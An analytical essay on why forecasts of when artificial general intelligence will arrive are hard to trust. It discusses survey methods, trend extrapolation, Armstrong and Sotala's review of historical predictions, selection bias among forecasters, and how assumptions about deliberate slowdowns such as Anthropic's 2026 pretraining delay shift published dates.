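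A researcher who predicts in the ESPAI survey that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 20 years away must have some idea of what AI still needs before it can do "every task", but respondents don't have to state it, so nobody can check it. The survey's dates for all tasks and for all occupations are decades apart, which suggests that many respondents had no settled idea.

Cotra's biological anchors model at least made the guess explicit, with anchors ranging from 10^28 to 10^41 operations. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what people measure and how. Readers with different beliefs about the brain may therefore finish Cotra's report with those beliefs unchanged.

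In the AI Futures Project's time-horizon method, the horizon at which an AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC) is a guess. Kokotajlo has cut his figure from three years to one. If the true requirement were thirty work-years instead of one, and the horizon doubled every four months, the AC would arrive about 20 months later. His group raised the possibility in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that no finite horizon is enough, in which case the extrapolation gives no date.

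AGI may need abilities that no current test measures, which would make the forecasts too early. But AI might automate AI research while it is still bad at most other jobs, then quickly become good at those too. In that case, forecasts based on when AI will master every kind of work would be too late.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, from goals that need a new idea. People predict the first kind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters extended a trend in computing power up to the level of the brain without arguing that AGI needed only grind. Anyone who forecasts AGI by extending trends in time horizons or revenue also assumes that grind is enough.

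If AGI needs new ideas, the trend-based dates are probably too early, unless AI supplies the ideas itself. AI doing so is easier to believe than it was in 2012, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades before most surveyed researchers expected. But Sarma and colleagues describe sceptics who think current systems may be unable to invent the designs that would replace them.

### Work without an answer key

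If AI's progress on tasks that a program can grade doesn't carry over to work with no agreed right answer, AGI arrival dates based on test results are too early.

Some evidence suggests that it does carry over. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. This involves judging which experiment to run, a skill that coding tests might have missed. However, P-Zero used tasks with verifiable outcomes, so its result doesn't cover judgments that nobody can check. Customers also pay far more for AI each year, presumably for some work that no program grades.

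A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 is evidence against carry-over. Experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they used AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, and METR's 2026 study found a modest speed-up. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because people's impressions are often the only measure of work that has no answer key. The useless evaluations that AI designed for METR in November 2026 are also evidence against carry-over.

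If AI's gains carry over to only part of a job, the rest can limit how much faster the whole job gets done. Suppose 70% of a researcher's work has checkable results, and AI does that part 20 times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The job then takes 33.5% of the original time, so the researcher works about three times as fast. Making the checkable part instantaneous would raise this only to 3.3 times.

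Halstead worries about a bottleneck of this kind in programming. He thinks it's plausible that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, how soundly an AI reasons and how reliably it does what its users want) will improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill. If so, growth in AI's help to programmers would slow, and the AC would arrive later than the trend implies.

### A century of dates and no scores

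Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding whether expertise in AI or in forecasting matters more.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to expect poor predictions of AGI. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who predict AGI usually get no feedback.

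To see how predictions about AI had turned out, Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 statements made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. The two researchers then tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do.

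Armstrong and Sotala tested two theories about how forecasters date the arrival of AI. The first is that forecasters place it just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. This theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions by "experts", 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by "non-experts". Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of such a habit, and concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI will arrive.

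The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it, so people such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026 without the correction.

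Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though there were few predictions and this range is wider than the original one.

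The collection also overrepresents people who like to make public predictions. Armstrong and Sotala counted a whole poll as one prediction, its median. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that most people Donald Michie polled at a London lecture series in 1972 expected something like human-level AI to take 50 years or more, so those who confidently promised it within 20 years were not typical even then. AI Impacts (2015) found that dates from surveys were about a decade later than those in voluntary public statements.

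Forecasts since 2020 are a poor fit for the old pattern of always predicting AGI in 20 years. The expected wait for HLMI in the researcher surveys nearly halved between 2016 and 2023, and some specialists now expect AGI within about two years. Forecasters may still be repeating a different old mistake.

Old failed forecasts are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, and I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Both were too early. But until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only by being too early, so every recorded failure is of that kind. If someone predicts 2090 and AGI arrives in 2040, the error won't be visible until 2040. The record is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but not to move the date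 later.

### Who becomes a forecaster

Most people who publish AGI dates find the subject interesting, and those who expect AGI soon have more reason to be interested. The specialists whose dates moved most in 2026 are a narrower group than superforecasters or surveyed researchers.

Suppose half of all qualified people think AGI is 10 years away and half think it is 40, and that the average of 25 happens to be right. If the first group is four times as likely to take up forecasting, the average forecaster will say

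(4 × 10 + 1 × 40) ÷ 5 = 16 years

Averaging ten forecasts gives roughly this figure, and averaging ten thousand gives almost exactly 16 years. Random errors cancel because some are too high and others too low, but a larger sample doesn't correct for the missing people whose forecasts would have raised the average. If a survey, a forecasting website and a team of modellers all recruit from this group, they will agree on about 16 years and all be nine years too early.

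It is hard to say how large the effect is in practice. In 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, researchers who worked on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the bias is probably no larger than the typical gap between groups, which was roughly two decades for these two. The data behind that limit is now over ten years old.

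People who work on AGI may also expect it sooner partly because they understand it better, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compared these explanations with selection and found that all of them would produce similar-looking graphs. Adding more sceptical outsiders to the average would therefore either correct a bias or throw away information, depending on which explanation is right.

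Money and reputation can push estimates earlier or later. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have an incentive to hype their work and raise funds, which favors early dates. Early dates also help anyone who wants a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their November forecast that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. For later dates, one old explanation of the habit of predicting AGI in 20 years is that it lets researchers claim to work on something important, and they will probably retire before anyone can prove them wrong.

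An incentive doesn't prove that a forecast is distorted. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, even though this weakened the case for urgency. Selection probably makes the specialists' dates somewhat too early, but the net effect of incentives is unknown.

### Dates for a world without a slowdown

Many published dates apply only if nothing interrupts AI development, but the forecasters don't all rule out the same interruptions:

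| Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Futures Project, before August 2026 | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Surveyors have used such conditions for a long time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes an earlier questionnaire that began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and produced a median of 2050. The ESPAI condition plainly covers a war that closes laboratories, but less clearly covers a law that limits the size of training runs, so respondents may have made different assumptions. The August condition rules out any such law.

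The AI Futures Project adopted its condition because its earlier forecasts had been ambiguous about slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters were allowing for slowdowns, but the forecasters admitted that they hadn't thought much about the question and that some of them had not allowed for any. Those who had may have moved to earlier dates in August partly because they stopped doing so.

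Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down and 10% if governments impose a pause, and thinks a pause is 40% likely. Her overall probability is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

A forecaster can truthfully publish 2028 as her median date for AGI if there are no deliberate slowdowns, even though she thinks AGI will probably not exist by then. Allowing for such slowdowns can only move a date later, and the question is by how much.

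Anthropic provided a small example in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

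In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this figure was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses far less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the period in which AI takes over research:

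| Policy | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm it. Only weeks earlier, that model had badly underestimated AI's effect on research.

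Much larger slowdowns are under discussion. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Amodei wants to slow AI development, but wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing it is "both infeasible and undesirable". Slowdowns could delay AGI by a few days or by more than ten years, depending on political decisions that forecasters cannot predict from trends in computing power or time horizons.

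Forecasts can also influence those decisions. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies worked to keep up with it. A widely believed early date for AGI could attract investment that helps developers meet it, or frighten governments into a pause that delays AGI past that date.

### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies hold the most informative data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code. Outsiders rely on company publications, employee surveys, and rumors. In August Halstead noted that his group's model didn't fully account for a rumored "pretraining overhang" that might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

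METR's report on Anthropic showed how much missing information can matter. Before the report came out, forecasters could have agreed perfectly while all lacking the same information.

Even public test scores can depend on private arrangements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

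Evidence that companies keep private could move the estimates either way. Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so outsiders may be underestimating AI. But they have little reason to publicise a failed training run or a method that has stopped working, and those would point to later dates. Even seeing the private evidence doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since company leaders know the most about the next generation of systems and have still mostly expected too much.
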